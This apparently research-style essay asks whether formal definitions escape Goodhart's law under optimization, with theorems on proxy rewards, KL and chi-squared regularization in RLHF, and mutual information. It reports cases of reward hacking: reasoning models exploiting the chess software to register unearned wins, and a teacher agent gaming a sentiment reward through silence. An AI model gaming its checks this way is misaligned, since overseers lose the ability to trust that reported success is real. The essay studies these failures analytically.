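# Do Formal Definitions Hold Up Under Optimization Better Than Informal Concepts?

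## The claim that mathematics escapes Goodhart's law, and the reply

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Many of its terms, such as "agent", "goal" and "safe", are informal concepts, which people use and recognise without an exact definition. Some alignment researchers think these concepts are too loose to build on. They want formal definitions, which state mathematically when a concept applies, and they expect a good enough formal definition to keep working where the informal concept would fail. Critics reply that a formal definition is itself a stand-in that somebody wrote for the concept, and that it can fail as other stand-ins do.

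Both sides start from the fact that people often cannot measure what they want, so they measure or maximize something related, called a proxy. Neth's examples in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) are test scores as a proxy for education and citation counts as a proxy for good research. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, whose original remark was narrower. Blackwell, in *Goodhart's Law*, paraphrases it as the claim that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

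The usual illustration of Goodhart's law is a story about a Soviet nail factory. In the version that the alignment researcher John Wentworth tells in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it produced, and within a few years it was making huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When the planners switched to rewarding total weight, the factory made nails like lumps of steel, which were no more useful. The story is not a documented case. RFE/RL's *Where To Start With Police Reform?* introduces it as an old Soviet joke, and Blackwell describes a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* in which a single colossal nail hangs from a crane and fills the month's quota.

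How badly a proxy fails depends partly on optimization pressure, meaning how thoroughly a process searches for the options that score highest on a given measure. *Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) uses random numbers to show how a thorough search makes rare results likely. A single draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has less than a one in ten thousand chance of exceeding 4, but the largest of a million draws will almost certainly exceed it.

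Strong optimization also magnifies small errors in the target. If you draw ten numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and pick the one furthest from 0.499, it will lie near 0 about as often as near 1, and moving the target to 0.501 changes very little. If you optimize harder by picking from a million numbers, the one furthest from 0.499 is almost certainly close to 1, while the one furthest from 0.501 is almost certainly close to 0. Garrabrant concludes that strong optimization calls for a mathematician's precision even from people who only want to be approximately right. He wants the kind of understanding that engineers have of steam engines and rockets, not certainty that a system is safe, which he considers an impossible standard.

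### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth wrote his essay to explain why some alignment researchers work on agent foundations, the study of philosophical-sounding questions such as what it means for a piece of the world to optimize something. He begins with a plan he calls stupid, in which people label plans or outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to produce the good ones. People will sometimes label bad things as good, so training will favour whatever looks good to the labellers. The trained system may also acquire a goal that merely coincided with the labels during training. His example is that evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans use condoms.

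Neither fault does much harm while the system stays close to its training conditions. Under strong optimization, he expects the mistaken labels to produce a world designed to look wonderful with nothing behind the facade, and he expects a system with an accidental goal to pursue that goal very hard. The general argument runs as follows:

1. Proxies that seem adequate at first break down under strong optimization.
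2. Aligning powerful AI involves strong optimization.
3. Some formal definitions do not break down under strong optimization.
4. So alignment needs formal definitions of that kind for goals, optimizers and similar notions.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Wentworth rejects the common belief that everything measurable is an imperfect proxy and that Goodhart's law is therefore inescapable. His counterexample is zero mutual information, a condition from information theory under which an eavesdropper can learn nothing from a leaking radio signal. He uses the term "true name" for a formal definition that keeps working as intended under heavy optimization. He wants true names for concepts such as optimization, goals, world models, abstraction and counterfactuals.

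A true name does not have to match its concept perfectly, and a short calculation makes clear how much slack it can have. Suppose a proxy *v* never differs from the true value *u* by more than some small amount ε, for any available option. Let *a* be the option with the highest proxy score and *b* the option with the highest true value. Then

*u*(*a*) ≥ *v*(*a*) − ε ≥ *v*(*b*) − ε ≥ *u*(*b*) − 2ε.

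If a proxy is always within ε of the true value, the option it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however thorough the search. A serious Goodhart failure therefore requires options for which the proxy is far from the true value, and an optimizer able to reach them. Most proxies have such options because people chose the proxies by looking at ordinary cases. Wentworth describes Goodhart's law as a failure of generalization, in which optimization leads to new conditions where the proxy no longer applies.

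Wentworth grants that the conclusion in step 4 goes further than the premises, since the survival of some formal definitions does not show that nothing else could survive. Competitive markets and reputation produced decent nails long before anyone had a mathematics of markets. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses each random key only once, looked secure before anyone could prove that it was. Researchers might likewise stumble on a working method of alignment. He worries that they might equally stumble on a broken one and not find out until too late, because the failures he describes look fine at first and people repeatedly got markets and encryption badly wrong before the theory existed. Read this way, "needs" is about being able to tell in advance that a method works.

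He also proposes a test for recognising a true name. Someone must show, mathematically and by experiment, that systems meeting the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept. For example, a definition of "agent" would pass if systems that met it also turned out to behave like agents in ways that aren't part of the definition.

Even people who share Wentworth's aims disagree about the experimental half of his test. Alex Altair, in *Agent foundations* (2025), defends looking for the mathematics of agency without running experiments. He wrote that the powerful agents he wants to understand did not yet exist, that existing AI models did not display the phenomenon, and that researchers lacked an understanding of information they already had. He also admitted that they were still working out which mathematical objects to study. A reader replying under Altair's post objected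 that a mathematical framework needs experiments to connect it to anything outside itself, and that humans and existing AI models are agent-like enough to test a theory on. The objection seems partly right, because without experiments, the remaining half of Wentworth's test cannot detect a definition of the wrong thing.

### Why no proof can show that a definition fits

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the classic account of how people replace an informal, more or less inexact concept with an exact one, a step he called explication. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, in 1950 he asked that the replacement be similar to the old concept, exact, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it should figure in many general laws or theorems. Carnap also saw that nobody can call an explication correct in the sense of capturing the old concept exactly, because the old concept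 is too inexact. For example, the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet" excluded Pluto. The new definition was clearer and kept the other eight planets, but nothing in the earlier use of the word could prove it correct.

The philosopher Peter Strawson argued against Carnap in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject and leaves the problem about the everyday concept unsolved. This is a practical danger in alignment, because engineers might prove that a system meets a formal definition of "safe" when the people living with the system wanted something else.

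Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, worked through the same difficulty for computer programs. Proving a program correct means proving that it satisfies a specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. Smith imagines a program that factors numbers, with this specification: given a number *C*, produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is valid, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1 in the specification. The programmer amends the specification to rule out 1, and a program that returns −1 and −14 satisfies the new version.

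Such a proof, Smith argued, shows that two formal descriptions agree. He thought computer scientists should drop the word "correctness" and speak of relative consistency. A proof cannot show that either description matches what the programmer meant, and adding more mathematics does not help, since each new formal statement would have to be checked against that intent too.

Optimization makes this worse. Smith's program runs into the gap between specification and intention by accident, and one test run reveals it. An optimizer compares a vast number of options by their score alone. If some option within its reach satisfies the definition but not the concept, and scores better than every option that satisfies both, a thorough enough search will select it, even if the search wasn't designed to exploit the gap.

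A defender of true names can answer that people can sometimes prove that a definition fits a concept, at least when they can say exactly what they want from the concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Mathematicians want ordered pairs to have only one property, which is that (*x*, *y*) equals (*z*, *w*) only if *x* = *z* and *y* = *w*. Kazimierz Kuratowski defined (*x*, *y*) as the set {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}, and a short proof shows that his definition has this property, so it captures everything mathematicians want from ordered pairs. "Agent" and "goal" have no such exact requirements. People expect many things of an agent, most of those expectations are informal too, and a researcher has to formalise each one before proving anything about it.

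### How far the reply goes

The strong version of the counter-argument is that every formalization fails somewhere if an optimizer pushes hard enough. Maier, Maier and David (2025) come close to this view in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that a learning algorithm requires an explicit mathematical objective, while human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases unstated, so some gap between the objective and the developer's real aim is inevitable. Because nobody can write the real aim down, nobody can calculate beforehand where further optimization will start to do harm. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization.

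Their reasons are good when applied to human preferences as a whole. But they do not obviously extend to concepts that people can state completely, such as the ordered pair, so they do not show that every formalization fails. The two sides disagree less about human values than they appear to. Wentworth speaks of the true name of human values only "insofar as such a thing exists", and suggests that researchers might instead formalize something else, such as corrigibility, a system's readiness to accept correction from people.

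The weak version, that being formal gives no protection by itself, is much harder to deny. Zero correlation, the condition that fails in Wentworth's radio example, is as mathematical as the condition that replaces it. Wentworth can accept the weak version and keep his argument, since he claims only that some formal definitions hold. A single definition that held up under heavy optimization would refute the strong version but not the weak one. The disagreement would then be about whether concepts like "goal" and "agent" have true names at all, and how anyone could recognise one before relying on it. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026), an unfinished post, observes that the field's progress has not brought its goal noticeably closer, but that critics have no principled proof that the goal is out of reach.

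### Three kinds of mismatch

Past cases can help settle this only if we are careful about what failed in each one, because people say "the mathematics failed" about quite different events.

In a mismatch of definition, something satisfies the formal definition but not the intended concept. Smith's factoring program is a pure case because its answer, 1 × 14, does equal 14 but is useless.

In a model mismatch, the definition and the proof are sound, but the real system breaks an assumption they rest on. Smith opens with an early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, which reported a large Soviet missile attack on October 5, 1960. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which its designers had not foreseen. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would probably not have helped, because it would have relied on the same model of the sky, which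 left out the moon.

A mismatch of check occurs when the procedure that tests whether something meets a definition accepts something that does not. Winning at chess, for example, has an exact definition. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were told to beat a chess engine. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally, they often exploited flaws in the software around the game so that it registered a win they had not achieved under the rules of chess.

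A mismatch of definition counts directly against the hope for a true name. In a mismatch of model, the definition may still be right even though it protected nobody, and the remedy is better knowledge of the world. A mismatch of check may not be evidence about the definition. These categories can overlap. One could also blame the false alarm at Thule on a poor definition of what counts as a missile signal. For each of the nine cases that follow, the questions are which of these mismatches occurred, if any, and how strong the optimization pressure was.

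## A utility function that leaves something out

The simplest formal version of the dispute uses two functions. A true utility function *U* gives the real value of every available option, and a proxy *P* gives the score that an optimizer maximizes instead. Both are exact, so vagueness cannot explain a failure. The remaining question is how much true utility the optimizer loses by maximizing *P* rather than *U*.

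### Close everywhere, or close on average

The previous section showed that if *P* is within ε of *U* on every available option, the option with the highest *P* is at most 2ε worse than the best one. A finer version of the proof shows which errors matter. Let *a* be the option with the highest *P* and *b* the option with the highest *U*. Suppose *P* overestimates *a* by *o* and underestimates *b* by *s*. Because *P*(*a*) ≥ *P*(*b*),

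*U*(*a*) + *o* ≥ *U*(*b*) − *s*, and so *U*(*b*) − *U*(*a*) ≤ *o* + *s*.

If neither error exceeds ε, this is the 2ε bound again. Errors on other options do not appear in the bound. But nobody knows beforehand which option will be *a*, and overestimating an option can put it at the top. A guarantee therefore has to cover every option the search can reach, which is why Wentworth treats Goodhart failures as problems of generalization rather than approximation.

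A small average error gives no such guarantee. Suppose there are a million options, and *P* equals *U* on all but one of them, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the remaining option, *P* is 100 and *U* is −100. The mean error is 200 divided by a million, or 0.0002. An optimizer then draws some of the options at random and keeps the one with the highest *P*.

| Options searched | Chance of meeting the bad option | Average true value of the choice |
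|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 10% | −9.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | −100 |

Searching about 100 options works best here. A search of 5,000 returns an excellent option 199 times out of 200, so a designer who tried it a few dozen times would probably see nothing wrong. On average, though, it does no better than picking at random. A search of all the options picks the bad one every time.

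This rise and fall is typical. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions on how optimization gets stronger, a bounded true reward has at most one turning point. As optimization increases, the true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once. The theorem does not locate the turning point, and Maier and colleagues point to this gap when they ask for a limit on optimization.

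### When the proxy ignores a feature

The million-option example had a bad option because somebody put it there. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a more natural way for *P* and *U* to diverge. In its model, a state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one for each feature people care about, and *U* increases with every feature. Each feature has a lower bound. Increasing any feature uses more resources, and a state is feasible only if its total resource use stays within a cap. The designer can write down only some of the features, so *P* increases with those and does not depend on the rest.

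The paper's first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a state that maximizes *P*, every feature that *P* leaves out is at its lower bound. If one of these features were above its bound, the optimizer could reduce it slightly without changing *P* and use the freed resources to increase a feature that *P* includes. The new state would be feasible and have a higher *P*, so the old one was not the maximum.

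The proof assumes that giving up any one feature frees resources for any other. When this is true, maximizing *P* takes resources from the unmentioned features even though *P* does not penalize them. The paper gives the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The first two are easier to measure, so the designers maximize those. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also tried every other pair of features as the proxy, and every pair eventually left true utility below its starting level.

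Driving features to their lower bounds need not be disastrous, since the bounds might be acceptable, so the second theorem concerns how bad the outcome can get. Its condition, called compactness, is that for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set, where feasibility ignores the lower bounds. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are infeasible or have too little utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds exactly when leaving out a feature can reduce utility without limit. That is, for any proxy of this kind, any omitted feature and any level of utility, however low, optimization ends at or below that level if the feature's lower bound is low enough.

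Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. A small example illustrates most of the issue. Suppose people care about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, with *U* = *x* + *y*. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither *x* nor *y* is negative. The best feasible state has *x* = *y* ≈ 3.32 and *U* ≈ 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the designer chooses *P* = *x*. Maximizing *P* gives *y* = 0 and *x* ≈ 4.25, so *U* is also about 4.25.

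Whether this counts as a failure depends on where the world started. *U* falls from 6 to 4.25 if the start was (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it was (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to imply by itself that optimization makes things worse than they were. The lower bound of 0 on *y* limits the damage. If *y* could fall to −100, the optimizer would take it there to gain another 0.07 of *x*, and *U* would end near −96.

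Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lower bound. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with a function that ranks all states in the same order but maps their values to between 0 and 1. Every feasible state then has a utility above 0, even those with arbitrarily negative features, so compactness fails. The optimizer still goes to the same corner and passes over the same better states. Because the failure persists after this rescaling, compactness cannot explain it.

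He proposes two conditions instead:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that maximizes *U*, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximizing *P* never reaches the best state.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. This implies that maximizing *P* eventually leaves people worse off than they started.

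The happiness example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting state. It fails Actual Balance from (2, 2) but satisfies it from (3, 3), because no state with *y* = 0 is worth more than 4.25. The new conditions also assume less about value. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance needs only a fact about which states are best.

Actual Balance is close to assuming its conclusion. Given that the optimizer will minimize the unmentioned features, it adds that minimizing one of them makes things worse than they are now. But designers can still use it to check a particular proxy, by asking whether any amount of what they measure could make up for losing all of something they don't. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department might accept slightly less significant papers to get many more of them, but no number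 of papers would make up for having no significance at all.

None of these results concerns the optimizer's speed or route. Suppose the optimizer in the example uses up spare resources before it starts to sacrifice *y*. As it moves from (2, 2) to (4, 2), *U* rises from 4 to 6, then falls to 4.25 by the end. Stopping at (4, 2) would have gained 2 units of utility instead of 0.25. Neth suggests stopping when true utility starts to fall, but he notes that people may not be able to tell when this happens, because the features getting worse are the ones they don't measure.

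In the report's terms, this is a mismatch of definition under unlimited optimization pressure. The final state maximizes *P*, and the only fault is what *P* leaves out.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the optimizer holds every unmentioned feature constant, a suitably chosen *P* rises and falls exactly with *U*. But nobody has a list of the unmentioned features. An easier substitute is to keep the system's behaviour close to what people already accept, in the hope that most of what they care about changes little.

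Developers of language models do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on human judgements, which serves as *P*, and then train the language model to score well on it. They also penalize the model for moving away from its earlier self. A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. The usual measure of how far it has moved from a trusted policy π₀ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

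KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*x*) log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)),

where the sum runs over responses *x*. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if π ever does something that π₀ never does.

KL divergence is itself a formal definition of an informal concept, "behaving much as before", so an optimizer may satisfy the definition and miss the concept. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen when *P* is heavy-tailed under the trusted policy, meaning that the chance of an extreme score shrinks more slowly than any exponential. There is then a policy with an average *P* as high as you like and a KL divergence from the trusted policy as small as you like.

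Suppose that under the trusted policy the chance of a score above a large number *t* is 1/*t*³. A new policy could behave almost exactly like the trusted one but give responses scoring above *t* with probability 10/*t*. These responses add at least 10 to the average score. When *t* is one million, they occur once in 100,000 responses, and the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. Raising *t* further reduces the divergence without reducing the gain.

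If the true utility is not heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the trusted one cannot have a much higher average *U*, so almost all of the gain in *P* is error. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, since the theorem shows only that people gain nothing over the trusted policy. Whether they lose anything depends on how bad the rare responses are.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors in *P* are light-tailed and independent of *U*, and *U* has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty makes the average true utility grow without limit. This can fail when the errors depend on *U*. In their counterexample, the errors are light-tailed and average to zero at every level of true utility, but they are large for mediocre options and zero for all others. Selecting for ever higher *P* then mostly selects mediocre options with large positive errors, so the average true utility stays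 bounded.

To see which result applies in practice, they measured two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. The scores of tens of thousands of random or model-written texts looked mostly light-tailed. A direct search for high-scoring texts found no stronger evidence of heavy tails. A policy that produced the search's best text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward. They note that a stronger search might find more extreme scores. They also doubt that the errors are independent, because other researchers had already found that true quality falls when developers optimize small reward models hard. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

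### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

These results assume that the trusted policy is available. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that developers usually have only a model that imitates the people they trust. Suppose those people never press a certain button, but the imitator, after finite training, presses it once in a thousand times. The imitator is still a good one, since the people's behaviour diverges from its predictions by about 0.001 nats. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes presses the button and they never do.

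Their main theorem shows how an optimizer could exploit this. The imitator in it is an ideal Bayesian predictor with a universal prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. The argument has four steps:

1. For every hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, there is a second hypothesis on which they behave the same way until some event *E* happens for the first time, and then pursue high reward by any means.
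2. The second hypothesis needs only a slightly longer program, say Δ bits longer, if *E* and the reward are simple to describe.
3. Until *E* happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data can lower the weight of the second relative to the first. It keeps at least 2^−Δ times as much.
4. After *E*, an optimizer can therefore switch to the reward-seeking behaviour at a total cost of about Δ bits of KL divergence, however long it goes on behaving that way.

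The bound doesn't depend on how safely the people really behave. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extraordinarily slow.

The paper shows that a limit on total variation distance, another standard way to compare probability distributions, is worse than a KL limit. With a total variation limit, only the actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one.

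They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The trained agent played a teacher and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded to a separate sentiment model. With a budget of 20 nats of divergence for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added little, much as the proof predicts. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less reliably. The authors doubt that even one in 22,000 (about *e*¹⁰) real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them.

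The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the argument requires a policy that is simple because it maximizes reward, whereas silence just happens to be simple. Even so, the theory identifies a different fault from the one Kwa and colleagues found. The KL limit works as stated, but its reference policy is not the one people trust.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that errs in one direction. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If the truth is among those hypotheses, the imitator never overestimates how likely the trusted people are to do something. An optimizer that stays within a given divergence of the imitator is then guaranteed to stay within the same divergence of the people. Similarly, in the finer bound at the start of this section, if *P* never overestimates,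 *o* cannot be positive, and the optimizer loses at most the amount by which *P* undervalues the best option. However, the cautious imitator must sometimes refuse to act and ask for help, and nobody knew how to build a practical version.

### Measures that make average accuracy count

Other researchers have replaced KL divergence with measures that react more strongly when a rare response becomes common. A short calculation shows why this helps. Let *C* be the average of π(*x*)/π₀(*x*) over responses drawn from the new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

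average error under π ≤ √*C* × root-mean-square error under π₀.

A designer who knows how accurate *P* is on ordinary behaviour can therefore bound its average error on the new behaviour, as long as *C* stays small. *C* can be very large even when the KL divergence is small. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats and *C* is about 100 million.

*C* is the chi-squared divergence, up to a constant. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses it to build a training method that provably resists over-optimization. With enough human comparisons, the trained model does about as well as any policy whose *C* is small. The proof assumes that the comparisons follow a standard statistical model of a fixed underlying reward, and that the policies under consideration include the best one. The method therefore guards against errors caused by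 too little data, but not against errors that arise because the designer's idea of the reward leaves something out.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, drop that restriction. They define a proxy as any reward that correlates with the true one under a base policy, whether a person wrote it or a system learned it. One of their examples is average vehicle speed, which tracks short commutes as long as people drive normally. They reject the stricter requirement that *P* stay within a constant of *U* everywhere, because in many realistic cases the two differ somewhere by arbitrarily large amounts. Their requirement is easy to meet. In the million-option example, *P* correlates with *U* at about 0.79 if the base policy picks at random. They prove that maximizing *P* minus a chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in *U*, and that a stronger correlation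 allows a smaller penalty. Their method also did better on the true reward in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in RLHF.

Two results extend this line of work. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the loss from training on an imperfect reward with a factor similar to *C*, and treats the choice of which responses to label as part of the design. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes a version of chi-squared. They prove that limiting this divergence caps the rise in *P* for many heavy-tailed rewards, though not for power laws like the 1/*t*³ example. Their theorem concerns only *P*, so a designer still needs some other reason to think that *U* has improved.

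All of these guarantees weaken as the policy moves away from familiar behaviour, so they are less useful when developers want a system to do things no person has done. Cohen and colleagues concede this about their own proposal.

### Where formality comes in

The hypotheses of these theorems concern how far *P* is from *U* and on which options, whether *P* ignores a feature, how low that feature can go, how heavy the tails are, whether the errors are independent of the true value, and how the system got its trusted policy. None of them concerns whether the proxy is formal. Every proxy in the theorems is already a mathematical function, including the ones that fail. Replacing an informal goal with an exact one therefore does not by itself meet any of the conditions under which optimization is safe.

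The theorems do not show that every formal proxy fails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that *P* depends on fewer features than *U*, so their result would not apply to a definition that included every feature. Critics such as Maier and colleagues have to argue separately that a formal definition will always leave something out.

Exactness does help with checking. If someone can write down both *P* and what they want from it, they can try to prove that the two agree on every option, including untried ones. Kuratowski's ordered pair passed a test of this kind. When *U* exists only in people's judgements, they can compare it with *P* only on the cases they have looked at, which can easily miss an error. In the million-option example, someone who checked 1,000 options at random would find no errors in *P* 99.9% of the time.

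## Mutual information and the leaking radio signal

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth uses an example from secure electronics to illustrate a definition that survives optimization. He imagines engineers who worry that a device will leak its internal signals through the radio waves it emits. They design it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the internal signals, but an adversary later uses fourth-order statistics to extract information from the radio signal anyway. He argues that if the engineers had required zero mutual information instead, no amount of effort would have let the adversary learn about the internal signals from the radio signal.

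Both conditions are formal, so the question is why one holds where the other fails.

### What correlation misses

The correlation between two quantities *X* and *Y* is

ρ(*X*, *Y*) = (E[*XY*] − E[*X*]E[*Y*]) / (σ*ₓ*σ*ᵧ*),

where E means the average and σ*ₓ* and σ*ᵧ* are the standard deviations. It measures how well a straight line predicts one quantity from the other. Mutual information instead compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if *X* and *Y* were unrelated:

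*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))].

Mutual information is the KL divergence from the previous section, measured in bits, between the actual joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent. Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, describe it as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing the other. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two variables are independent.

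Suppose a wire inside the device carries a voltage *X* of −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely, and the leaked signal is *Y* = *X*². Then E[*X*] = 0 and E[*XY*] = E[*X*³] = 0, so the correlation is zero. But an adversary who sees *Y* can tell whether the voltage is 0. Before seeing *Y*, the adversary's uncertainty about *X* is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Afterwards it is zero if *Y* = 0, which happens one third of the time, and one bit if *Y* = 1, because −1 and 1 are still equally likely. The average is 0.667 bits, so the mutual information is 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits. Seeing *Y* raises the adversary's chance of guessing the voltage correctly from one third to two thirds.

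As *Mutual information sees what correlation can't* (2026) points out, one variable can completely determine another while their correlation is zero. Correlation averages products of two factors, while a fourth-order statistic such as E[*X*²*Y*²] averages products of four. In this example, the correlation between *X*² and *Y*² is 1, and an adversary who experimented on a copy of the device could find that correlation quickly.

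Wentworth's earlier *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?* tells a longer version as invented history. The statistician Karl Pearson proposes his squared correlation as a measure of information. Its properties are sensible. It is 0 with no information and 1 with perfect information, and it is symmetric and easy to calculate. Bell Telephone uses it to design a secure military system, and a colonel later complains that the enemy has been reading the messages. Bell could patch the design by also requiring zero correlation between various functions of the secret and the signal, but the list of requirements would soon become unmanageable. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then proposes mutual information, the number of bits a sender saves when the receiver already knows the other variable.

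If the engineers could add every possible patch, they would reach zero mutual information. Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent, which means that every bounded function of one has zero correlation with every bounded function of the other. Zero mutual information therefore rules out every way of analysing the signal, not only the one ruled out by zero correlation.

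Mutual information can also be too strict. A comment under the earlier essay describes applying a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, to a random number *X* and to *X* + 1. The two results share a great deal of mutual information, but nobody with limited computing power could find the link once *X* was gone. For someone guarding a secret, counting leaks that no feasible adversary could use is much safer than missing real ones, as correlation does, but it can rule out practical designs. Most modern encryption relies on computational definitions of security instead.

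### Why analysis cannot create information

The main reason to trust zero mutual information is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Suppose an adversary computes *Z* from the signal *Y*, perhaps with the help of random numbers that have nothing to do with the secret *X*. Then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

The proof counts the information in *Y* and *Z* together in two ways:

*I*(*X*; *Y*, *Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*).

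The bar means "given". Because the adversary made *Z* from *Y* alone, *Z* adds no information about *X* once *Y* is known, so *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) = 0. The last term cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. *The Telephone Theorem* applies this to the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Each player works only from what the previous player said, so information about the original message can fall at each step but never rise.

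If the radio signal has zero mutual information with the secret, then so does anything an adversary computes from the signal. The adversary's best guess is right no more often than it would have been without the signal. The theorem holds for any method of computation, including those nobody has invented, and for any running time, so it holds no matter how hard the adversary optimizes the computation.

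The theorem also shows that the definition fits the concept, at least if "reveals nothing" means that nobody can guess the secret better with the signal than without it. Zero mutual information guarantees this. Like Kuratowski's ordered pair, the definition has to meet a requirement that someone can write down in full.

### The one-time pad

The one-time pad achieves this kind of secrecy, at least in theory. Shannon proved in the 1940s that it is perfectly secret. The message *M* is a string of *n* bits, and the key *K* is a random string of the same length. The sender combines them bit by bit using the operation ⊕, which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ, and transmits the ciphertext *C* = *M* ⊕ *K*. The receiver has the same key and recovers the message as *C* ⊕ *K*.

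The proof needs every one of the 2ⁿ possible keys to be equally likely, whatever the message. For any message *m* and ciphertext *c*, exactly one key turns *m* into *c*, namely *m* ⊕ *c*. Therefore

*P*(*C* = *c* | *M* = *m*) = *P*(*K* = *m* ⊕ *c*) = 2⁻ⁿ.

The right-hand side does not depend on *m*, so every message is equally likely to produce the ciphertext that the adversary sees. The ciphertext therefore gives no information about the message, and *I*(*M*; *C*) = 0. An adversary who tried every key would get every possible *n*-bit message, with no way to tell which one was sent.

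Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as uncertain as the message. Long messages need long keys, which makes it tempting to use a key twice. If the sender does so, the adversary can combine the two ciphertexts:

*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = (*M*₁ ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*M*₂ ⊕ *K*) = *M*₁ ⊕ *M*₂.

When a sender uses the same key for two messages, XORing the ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves *M*₁ ⊕ *M*₂. An adversary who guesses that the first message begins with "Dear Sir" can then work out the first eight characters of the second, and if they are readable, the guess was probably right. The amount of information leaked about the pair of messages is exactly the uncertainty in *M*₁ ⊕ *M*₂, which is usually large for ordinary text. Shannon's theorem remains true, but it assumes a fresh key for each message, so the failure is a mismatch between the theorem's model and what the sender did.

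### What else the adversary can see

Another comment under Wentworth's post calls his claim about the radio signal flatly wrong. No two of the radio signal, the device's electricity use and the private key might have any mutual information, yet the signal and the electricity use together might reveal the key.

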